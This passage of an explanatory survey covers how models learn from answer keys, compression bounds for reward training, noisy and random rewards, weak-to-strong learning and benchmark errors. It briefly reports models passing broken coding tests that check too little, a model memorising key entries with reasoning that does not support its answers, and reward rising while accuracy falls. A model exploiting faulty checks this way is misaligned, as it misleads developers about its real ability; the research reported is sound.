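Later authors questioned how much the high scores meant. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) argues that the training and test expressions were far too similar, and that combining the three methods may have taught the model several sets of quirks instead of removing them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations* (2020) reports that Davis compared the model to "the worst possible student in a calculus class", one who handles symbols through sheer repetition without understanding the concepts. The failure on x⁵ sin(x) supports this criticism, but the correct integrals still count, since anyone can check them by differentiating.

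*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) applies the backward method to a problem with no known general solution. A dynamical system is a set of equations for how quantities, such as the positions of planets, change over time. It is stable around a resting point if it stays close to that point whenever it starts close enough. One way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. In symbols, if the system is ẋ = f(x), a Lyapunov function V must satisfy ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0, where the gradient ∇V points in the direction V rises fastest.

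Alfarano and colleagues chose V first and then built a system to suit it. They combined motion that lowers V with motion at right angles to its gradient, which leaves V unchanged. They had to avoid giving the answer away. If f is simply −∇V, the learner can recover V by integration, which is an easier problem. In their polynomial example, a learner asked for the roots of 2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7) can copy 3, 5 and 7 from the question, but can't do so if the polynomial is multiplied out. They therefore simplified the finished systems to hide traces of the construction. They also cite Yehuda and colleagues, who observed that answer keys built backward for hard problems sometimes concentrate on the easier cases.

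A model trained on a million backward-made polynomial systems solved 99% of new ones from the same generator. Unlike the integration model, it also did well on questions made another way, solving 73% of systems that had been generated at random and solved with existing software. Adding 300 software-solved examples of a related, easier problem to the training set raised the second figure to 83%.

The next test used random systems whose stability nobody had established. The best models generated 50 candidates for each system, and an automatic checker picked out any correct one. They found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of polynomial systems with up to five equations, compared with 2.1% for the best existing method tested. For systems that included functions such as sines and exponentials, the figures were 12.7% and 3.5%. An unknown number of these systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function,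 so the models solved a higher share of the solvable ones. For the non-polynomial systems, the strictest check covers only a chosen region around the resting point, which is weaker than a proof for the whole space.

Twenty-five first-year master's students also had 30 minutes to try three problems each. They solved seven of the 75 problems (9.33%), while the model scored 84% on the collection that the problems came from. Existing software could solve every problem in that collection, so the new functions for random systems are better evidence that the model went beyond its makers' methods.

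In a further experiment, Alfarano and colleagues did use the checker's results in training. Adding 1,000 of the model's own verified solutions to its training data raised its success on newly generated polynomial systems with up to five equations from 9.6% to 11.9%. Adding 5,000 gave no further gain on those systems and reduced accuracy on the software-solved systems from 84% to 72%.

Building a backward key takes random functions, the rules of differentiation and a method of construction. The questions already determine the answers, so the model's gain came from computation, as it learned regularities in the pairs that made integration easier. The same kind of key fails for factoring products of primes because no learner has found any such regularity in those pairs.

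### A guarantee for models with billions of parameters

The formula for m depends on how many rules a learner might adopt. For a language model with billions of weights, that number is so large that the guarantee is usually vacuous, meaning it ensures no better performance than guessing. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) described earlier compression-based bounds for pretraining on text as vacuous at the billion-parameter scale.

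Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained what they describe as the first useful guarantees for reward training at this scale. They treat the base model as fixed and count only the change that training makes to it. If a file of C bits can describe the change, then it is one of at most 2^C changes with descriptions of that length, and C ln 2 can take the place of ln|H|. For pass-or-fail marks, with probability at least 1 − δ,

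true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m],

where m is the number of training questions and n the number of attempts at each. The square root appears because the model need not answer every training question correctly. As in the proof for a finite class, the argument adds up the probabilities that bad rules look good by luck, but it allows changes with short descriptions a larger share of the total. Language models also choose their words at random. The proof handles this by drawing the random numbers in advance, which makes each attempt a fixed function of the question, those numbers and the change to the model.

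The guarantee covers all possible changes at once, so it holds however the developers found the one they use. Zhu, Alur and Kang relied on this when they trained their model. They first trained a "teacher", a copy of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with an ordinary LoRA adapter, on pass-or-fail marks. They then trained a "student" copy to imitate the teacher's word choices on the student's own attempts, allowing only 3,984 numbers to change. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result. The files were 3,426 to 7,987 bits, all under one kilobyte. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a post from Bridgewater AIA Labs, where two of the three authors work, says that a useful guarantee needs a file of at most a few kilobytes. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for this model is more than 500 times too large.

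For mathematics, the training set had 456,285 questions and the file had 7,726 bits. With 64 attempts per question and δ = 0.05, the penalty in the formula is just under 9 percentage points. Estimating the measured accuracy from a sample of 4,096 questions adds about two more. For Text-to-SQL, where the model turns ordinary questions into database queries, 2.5 million training questions reduce the total to about 6 points. Across mathematics, Text-to-SQL, programming and general knowledge, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

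Testing a model on fresh questions gives a tighter estimate of its accuracy and requires no compression. With 4,096 questions, the margin at the same confidence is about two points. The compression result matters more for explaining where correct answers come from. The mathematics file has about one bit for every 59 training questions, so it can't store an arbitrary answer key. Whatever training added must apply to many questions at once, and the correct answers also depend on the 4-billion-parameter base model. Other researchers have made the change from training even smaller, down to 13 parameters.

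The size of the improvement in Text-to-SQL is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from learning the reply format, which takes very little information. In training, a reply without the required tags scored −1, a wrong query 0 and a correct one 1. On that scale, the base model averaged 0.04 and the student 0.64, with a guarantee of 0.56.

The guarantee applies only to new questions from the same source as the training questions, and it assumes that the base model was fixed independently of those questions. Some of the mathematics questions come from a collection published in 2024, before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026. If Qwen3.5's pretraining data included those questions and their answers, high accuracy on them could partly reflect memory, and the proof would no longer establish how well the student does on questions that neither it nor the base model has seen.

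## An answer key with mistakes in it

Now suppose that at each of the 1,048,576 positions, the cut-off key lists the opposite of the correct answer with probability η, independently of the other positions. If η is 0.2, about 210,000 entries are wrong, and the learner doesn't know which.

Halving the line with one mark per step no longer works. A single wrong entry sends the learner into the wrong half, and the chance that all 20 entries it relies on are correct is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Neighbouring positions nearly always have the same correct answer, so the learner can instead test 101 positions around the middle at each step and use the majority answer. Unless the cut-off lies among those positions, the majority is wrong less than one time in a billion. After 13 steps and about 1,300 marks, the learner has located the cut-off to within a couple of hundred positions. It can then answer more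 than 99.9% of the questions correctly, including nearly all of those with a wrong entry in the key.

This learner gets no credit for being right where its key is wrong, so it scores about 80% when graded with the key. A pupil who memorised the whole key would score 100% but answer a fifth of the questions wrongly.

### What random mistakes cost

A label is the answer the key stores for a question. On an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, a reliable label carries one bit. A label with error rate η carries 1 − H(η) bits, where H is the entropy formula for a single mark. This is 0.28 bits at η = 0.2 and zero at η = 0.5, where the label is unrelated to the correct answer. Learning the 20 bits of the cut-off therefore takes at least 72 labels instead of 20.

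Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out what a learner should do with random examples of this kind. No rule may fit all the labels, so the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest. Consider a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of questions. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The rate of disagreement is

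d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the labels at the rate η. At η = 0.2, a rule that is wrong on 10% of questions disagrees with 26% of labels, compared with 20% for the true rule. The mistakes in the labels reduce the gap between the two rules from 10 points to 6. Random scatter in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many examples. In general the factor is 1/(1 − 2η)², which reaches 100 at η = 0.45. Counting bits gives a somewhat different factor at η = 0.2, about 3.6, but the two grow in the same way as η approaches one half.

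The lowest disagreement rate also gives the learner an estimate of how faulty the key is, but that estimate depends on the hypothesis class. Suppose the key has no mistakes, but the true rule is a cut-off with exceptions at every fifth position. A learner that considers only cut-offs will again find a disagreement rate of 20%, and it will replace 200,000 correct entries with wrong ones.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take too much computation, as it does for parity. Angluin and Laird prove that the search is NP-complete even for rules that only require certain features to be present, so no known method is fast in every case. For one broad family of logical rules, they avoid the search by testing each part of the rule separately.

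Neural networks can learn from far worse labels than these. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled examples to standard image collections. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 for each correctly labelled example. At that level, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. A convolutional network trained on them still identified 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one.

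These results fit the inverse-square rule surprisingly well. A yes-or-no key with η = 0.2 is equivalent to one in which 60% of the labels are reliable and the other 40% come from coin tosses, so the reliable share is 1 − 2η. In the image experiments, this share is 1/(1 + α). To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed 22,000 examples at α = 10, including 2,000 with clean labels, and 510,000 at α = 50, including 10,000 with clean labels. The total grew by a factor of 23, close to the rule's prediction of (51/11)², or 21.5.

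An answer key stores one answer per question, but in most of these experiments the same image appeared many times with fresh random labels. Rolnick and colleagues therefore repeated one experiment with a different image for every random label and got essentially the same results. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) later proved that, given unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K for K classes. For ten classes this limit is 90%, the point at which the labels carry no information. The proof assumes that all wrong labels are equally likely.

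### The same mistake at every attempt

With pass-or-fail marks on open questions, a checker can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one. Let f be the rate at which it passes wrong answers and m the rate at which it fails right ones. The expected reward for an attempt is

(1 − m) · P(correct) + f · (1 − P(correct)) = f + (1 − f − m) · P(correct).

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, a model that is always wrong earns an average reward of 0.1, and one that is always right earns 0.8. As long as f + m is below 1, more correct answers bring more reward on average, so the errors slow learning down without changing what the learner should aim for. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a faulty checker as a random channel of this kind and derives corrections for it. One correction, which follows from the formula, is to subtract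 f from each reward and divide by 1 − f − m. The result averages P(correct).

The formula assumes that an error depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the question or on which wrong answer the learner gave. A fixed key violates this assumption. The sheet lists 54 as the product of 7 and 8, so on that question 54 always passes and every other answer, including the correct 56, always fails. If a human marker misjudged a fifth of attempts at random, about thirteen of sixteen attempts answering 56 would pass, and the learner could work out the right answer by trying often enough. With the sheet, no number of attempts at 7 × 8 will reveal the mistake. The learner can discover it only from other questions, such as 7 × 7 = 49 and 7 × 9 = 63, if it expects multiples of 7 to go up in equal steps.

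The same limit applies to the cut-off. Moving it one place to the right changes the correct answer to only one question. There is a 20% chance that the author reversed that entry, in which case the misplaced cut-off fits the key better than the true one. So even a learner that has read every entry can't be sure of the exact position.

How a wrong entry affects training also depends on which answers the learner produces. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes "active" wrong labels, which the model itself sometimes produces, from "inactive" ones, which it doesn't. With an inactive label, every attempt is marked wrong, and under GRPO identical marks have no effect on the weights. An active label rewards the mistake and penalises the right answer.

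### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Other answers in the key can expose a mistake only if they don't repeat it. Suppose whoever wrote an arithmetic key added fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 is given as 2/5. If a tenth of the questions are fraction sums, 90% of the key is right, and one simple rule fits all the wrong answers. A learner that finds this rule gets full marks but gets every new fraction sum wrong. The key's average error rate of 10% doesn't show that the mistakes follow a rule.

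Less regular errors can also mislead a learner. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, a and b, that both belong to a category. Item a makes up 10% of the examples and has a wrong label 60% of the time, while b makes up 90% and has a wrong label 48% of the time. The true rule, that both belong, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The false rule that only b belongs disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that minimises disagreements will choose it, even though fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

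Rolnick and colleagues tested a milder version, with 20 random labels for each clean one and a bias towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to its level under unbiased noise until the most common wrong label was about as likely as the right one. A learner can therefore tolerate many wrong answers to a kind of question as long as the right answer remains the most common.

### Learning from weaker players and weaker models

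Human mistakes fall somewhere between coin tosses and the fraction rule. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues studied them in chess by training transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online games. They limited the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The players' moves serve as the answer key here, though the models train on them directly instead of being marked against them.

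Against Stockfish, a strong chess program set to low levels, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above that of any player whose games they had studied. They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely output. At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the players' mixture of good moves and blunders, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their idealised assumptions, such a mixture can't beat the best of the players. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the move it rates most likely, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Similarly, a learner that copied the careless key's 80:20 mixture of right and wrong answers would be right 80% of the time, while one that always gave the more common answer would be right every time.

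Lowering the temperature of the model trained on players rated up to 1000 raised the estimated chance of winning from a position by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

The third model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. In common positions, the players' moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. The remaining errors may be weaknesses that the players share, which a vote preserves. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert. The voting model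 avoids individual players' errors mainly by choosing moves that other players had already found.

A weaker model's labels are a harder test, because its mistakes depend on the question. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong language models on labels from weak ones and measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

(accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

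If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the share of the gap recovered is one half. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. The share rose to nearly 80% when the training procedure also encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions where they contradicted the labels. The methods worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

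GPT-4 could work out the right answers from GPT-2-level labels because it had already learned a great deal about language in pretraining. The labels mostly had to indicate which task to perform. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model outperforms its weak teacher by at least the amount on which they disagree. According to the same analysis, a strong model trained for too long starts to fit the teacher's mistakes.

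### Reward training with a faulty key

In all these experiments the learner saw the labels. The evidence for language models trained on pass-or-fail marks is more recent and less encouraging. Earlier work had reported that a model trained on a mathematics key with only wrong answers came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on a correct key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong entries by hand and found that eight were right. In some cases the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Using GPT-5 Pro and further manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the entries and kept 12,769 wrong ones.

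They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on the cleaned-up wrong key. It scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, its success rate was up to 6.1 points lower than before training. The wrong answers came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them, and its average reward was 149% higher than with the correct key even though its accuracy was lower.

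Using random whole numbers as the stored answers did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. This counts against the idea that wrong answers are harmless when the model can't reach them. A model will rarely produce the stored number when it is picked at random between 1 and 1,000, but when it does, the checker rewards the faulty reasoning that led there, and no rewards for sound reasoning offset this.

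Partly wrong keys are closer to what developers use, and findings on them differ. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% of the entries wrong and found no safe level of error. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the correct answers in a 2,048-question key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, models trained on a key with 30% wrong entries had test results close to those of models trained on a clean key. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong entries, while Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen on problems about graphs, began to deteriorate at 50%. The findings may differ partly because of standards, since a loss of a point or two still counts as "close". Rahman and colleagues also trained only on problems that the model sometimes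 but not always solved, so it could already produce a right answer to each one.

The Qwen result is the best evidence here that a reward-trained language model can do well despite a mostly wrong key. One plausible reason is that no single method produces the wrong answers to different problems, while a sound method is rewarded on every problem with a correct entry. On mathematics, Llama seems instead to have memorised the entries, right or wrong, since its reward during training rose almost as fast on badly corrupted keys as on the clean one. Even when its answers were correct, its written reasoning often failed to support them, according to another language model used as a judge.

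Rahman and colleagues then varied the model's earlier training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions with the reasoning written out, and then trained it on a key in which 70% of the entries were wrong. Its test results did not improve meaningfully. When they first pretrained the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, the same procedure did produce gains. Since the key was equally faulty both times, the model's ability to learn from it despite the mistakes came from the extra pretraining.

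Attempts to fix the problem inside the training procedure have helped less. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO on a half-wrong key, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO on a clean key. One variant used a correction from Cai and colleagues, which didn't help consistently even when given the true error rates. Zhu and Kang attribute this to the correction's assumption that errors are independent of the question, whereas real mistakes depend on it.

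### How often real keys are wrong

Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes that nobody had planted, using BIRD, a collection of questions in ordinary language with matching database queries. They took 600 of its training questions at random and had one person correct each entry and another verify the correction, changing 372 of them, or 62%. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters all scored higher after training on the corrected version, by 5.7 to 12.1 points on a separately corrected test.

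Well-regarded test sets have serious errors too. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems written and reviewed by specialists. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

In SWE-bench Pro, models add features to real software, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of software engineers found 249. Some tests fail working programs because they require details that aren't in the instructions, while others check so little that an incomplete program passes. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than the roughly 70%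 that are sound, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones.

FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro are test sets, so their mistakes distort the scores developers report but don't affect what models learn unless the questions leak into training. Still, the mistakes show how hard it is to write a correct key to difficult questions, even for experts who take great care. One way to find such mistakes is AI-assisted review. A month before the FrontierMath update, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that such a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI then had people check the flags before it changed the key.

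## Language models that improve on very little information from the key

A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning and receive only a pass-or-fail mark, which carries at most one bit of information. This looks like a very slow way to learn, yet developers have used it to make models much better at mathematics and programming. Either a few bits are enough to produce large improvements, or much of the improvement comes from somewhere other than the key.

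### One mark for thousands of tokens

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares the information available in pretraining and in reward training. During pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then sees the actual token, which can reveal up to 16 bits if the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and the preceding text makes most tokens easier still to predict. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he notes that GPT-4's weights could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

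In reward training, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, a hard American school competition, and a later version used about 23,000. Ord therefore estimates that reward training provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 generated tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses an attempt takes a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million. By these estimates, pretraining offers 30,000 times as much information per token as reward training does on competition problems, and 3 million times as much as it does on long tasks.

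The total information from the key over a whole training run is also small. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and other researchers at Thinking Machines describe an experiment with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each. By their count, the marks carry at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards without first being trained on worked examples, made 5.3 million attempts, so its marks would fit in less than a megabyte.

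Thinking Machines predicted from this count that a very small adapter could store everything reward training could teach. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, and in reward training it did as well as training all 8 billion. In supervised training on large collections of text, small adapters fell behind as they reached their capacity.

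Most marks carry less than one bit, and at a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 the average is about 0.011 bits. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 does four-fifths of its training below a pass rate of 1 in 10, where a mark carries less than half a bit on average. By this argument, reward training is practical only after pretraining has raised the pass rate to a reasonable level.

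Ord cautions that his figures are limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. He adds that developers can award partial marks, and that many of the bits in pretraining are worth little, such as those that specify the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that reward training makes a model much better at the tasks it practises but adds little breadth, whereas pretraining improves thousands of skills that nobody had in mind.

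### When a few bits are enough

The low count is less of a problem if every bit concerns the task. A mark shows whether the learner's attempt worked, while most of the information in a page of text concerns phrasing and incidental detail. How many bits the learner needs also depends on where it starts. Suppose one in 1,024 of the changes training could make to a model would let it solve most of the problems. Ten bits are then enough to pick one out, even if describing the skill in full would take billions. If a fraction q of the possible changes would work, the learner needs about log₂(1/q) bits. For a network with random weights, q is so small that the network could not learn to write a sentence from a few thousand marks.

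Mao and colleagues provide evidence on how much the starting point matters. They used the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, whose developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at many points during training. They trained each checkpoint on arithmetic word problems generated from templates, with correct marks, for 500 updates of four attempts each. The marks therefore carried at most 2,000 bits.

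A checkpoint from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, improved by only 0.4 percentage points on average. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, started at 2.5% and improved by 79.5 points. Part of the difference may be that the early checkpoint rarely passed, so its marks carried little information. At its initial accuracy of 0.5%, 2,000 marks carry only about 90 bits. But two other checkpoints both started at 3.5%, and the best of four runs from each reached 55% for the one trained on more text and 8.5% for the other. Those starting accuracies were measured with each model always choosing its most likely next token, so the more varied attempts they made during training may have differed in quality.

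### A change of 208 bits

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, measured how small the change from reward training can be. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts by finding the two strongest patterns in each of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix W, the matrices U, Σ and V describe these patterns, and the trained version of W is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

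The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which strengthen, weaken or mix patterns already in the model. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the total number trained can be as low as one.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, after training that adjusted only 13 parameters. Each parameter takes 16 bits, so the whole change fits in 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 training questions in each of three passes, and so received 90,000 marks. The final weights could hold at most 208 bits of information from those marks, about one bit for every 36 questions. Morris and colleagues also chose the best of seven learning rates by its results, which could add at most 2.8 bits, so training can't have stored anything like a list of the answers in the model.

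The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model. The score in the text is 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. The score in a table of results from earlier work by other researchers is 88.2%, which makes the gain less than 4 points. The results on harder tests are more informative. For these, Morris and colleagues trained the model on 8,523 difficult competition problems.

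| Test | Untrained | 13 dials | All 7.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 27.1% | 38.6% |

Training 13 dials gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights, averaged over these tests and GSM8K. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems, it gave very little of that gain, and the model needed 196 dials to come close to full training. Two hundred bits were therefore not enough for everything a model can learn from reward training.

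Supervised training worked less well with the same small number of trainable parameters. A model trained on worked solutions to the GSM8K questions reached 83% with 13 parameters. With 120, it reached 84%, compared with 95% for reward training. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a solution has to use capacity on every detail of the wording, because nothing in the solution indicates which details matter. Rewards do indicate this, at least on average, because helpful features appear more often in attempts that pass.

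They also suggest that so small a change could work because the knowledge needed to solve the problems may already be in the weights, so training only has to change the model's style, for instance by making it write longer answers. The differences between model families fit this theory. Llama models needed about ten times as many dials as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. This may be because Qwen2.5 saw similar problems during pretraining.

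Developers can shrink the key instead of the change. Morris and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which reward training succeeded, under certain settings, with a single training question. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, the key has at most 10 bits. After the first attempt that passes, the marks give no further information about the key, but they continue to change the weights by making the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. If the model then does better on other problems, its methods must have come from somewhere other than that one stored answer.

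### Rewards from coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues removed the key altogether and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

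Mao and colleagues prove that training with coin-toss rewards gets no information about correctness from the rewards. If two training runs have the same starting weights, questions and coin tosses, they end with the same weights, even if the unused answer key is correct in one run and wrong in every entry in the other. The model writes the same first attempts in both runs and receives the same rewards, so it makes the same update and writes the same second attempts, and so on. With n real marks, different keys could lead to up to 2ⁿ different sets of final weights, whereas fixed coin tosses lead to only one.

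Real marks, unlike marks assigned by coin toss, can help a learner with a calculation it couldn't do in practice on its own, even when the questions already determine the answers.

Coin tosses can move the model a long way from where it started, even though their average push is zero. The average is zero because any set of tosses is as probable as its opposite, with every 1 and 0 swapped, and the two give exactly opposite pushes. But the model is trained on only one set of tosses at a time, and 500 nonzero pushes can add up.

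The model's average accuracy can also change when the average push is zero. Suppose that accuracy is 20% now, would be 15% after a step one way, and would be 60% after an equal step the other way. If both steps are equally likely, expected accuracy rises to 37.5%. Mao and colleagues give the general formula for a smoothly varying measure f and a small step size η. The expected change is approximately

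(η²/2) tr(∇²f · C),

where ∇²f describes how f curves around the present weights and C describes how widely the random pushes spread in each direction. The model and the questions affect both quantities. The result can just as easily be negative, so the formula explains why coin tosses can have an effect without predicting an improvement. It is also only a guide to real training, because standard software rescales each push using the pushes before it.

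Random rewards are as likely to go to incorrect attempts as to correct ones. The key of random whole numbers that did so much damage in Zhu and Kang's experiments was different because it marked almost every correct attempt wrong.

### Clipping, memorised answers and lucky rewards

Shao and colleagues suggested that the gains came from clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can go. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the model wrote the attempt, the procedure stops pushing it further in that direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so clipping limits only downward pushes, at 0.72. A token at 0.1 is limited in both directions, at 0.12 and 0.08. Random pushes may therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most often. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning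 in the style of computer code, which Shao and colleagues think produced the gains.

Later evidence suggests that clipping isn't necessary. Chen, Li and colleagues argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. In one set of experiments by Mao and colleagues, no token's probability moved far enough to trigger clipping. Accuracy still rose by more than 10 points in 5 of the 15 runs that used coin tosses and groups of four attempts. Shao and colleagues themselves reported some successful runs without clipping.

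Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues, whose work the review draws on, also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady gains but random rewards did not.

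In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues propose that random rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. They located middle layers that appear to retrieve the answers and later layers that adapt to the retrieved answers. If they are right, the improvement did depend on information about the correct answers, which the model had already learned from pretraining text.

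Memorised answers probably account for much of the MATH-500 result, given the reconstruction test and the missing gains on AIME 2025. They can't account for every gain from random rewards, because in some runs Mao and colleagues observed large improvements on newly generated arithmetic problems, where the model had no answers to remember. It may have remembered methods instead. OLMo-2's developers included many school-style word problems in mid-training, a stage after pretraining that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts.

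Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how often the model's attempts are correct. If 90% of attempts are correct, about 90% of the rewards go to correct attempts even when a coin flip decides each reward. The coin flip also withholds rewards from half of the correct attempts, but an accurate model produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck. Random rewards should therefore harm stronger models less and be more likely to improve them. This would explain why models respond differently to random rewards without assuming that they have memorised the test.

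### The same attempts with two different learners

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the attempts alone could explain the difference. They took the OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each wrote four attempts at each of 500 arithmetic problems, and coin tosses decided the rewards. Copies of both checkpoints then trained, without clipping, on the same stored attempts with the same rewards, so both learners were rewarded for the same wrong answers. They repeated this 16 times with new attempts and new tosses, and tested each trained model on 200 other problems.

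The table gives final accuracy. The medians come from the 16 individual scores in each group.

| Source of the attempts | Learner | Start | Mean | Median | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 18.0% | 11.5% | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
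| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 27.2% | 19.0% | 57.0% |

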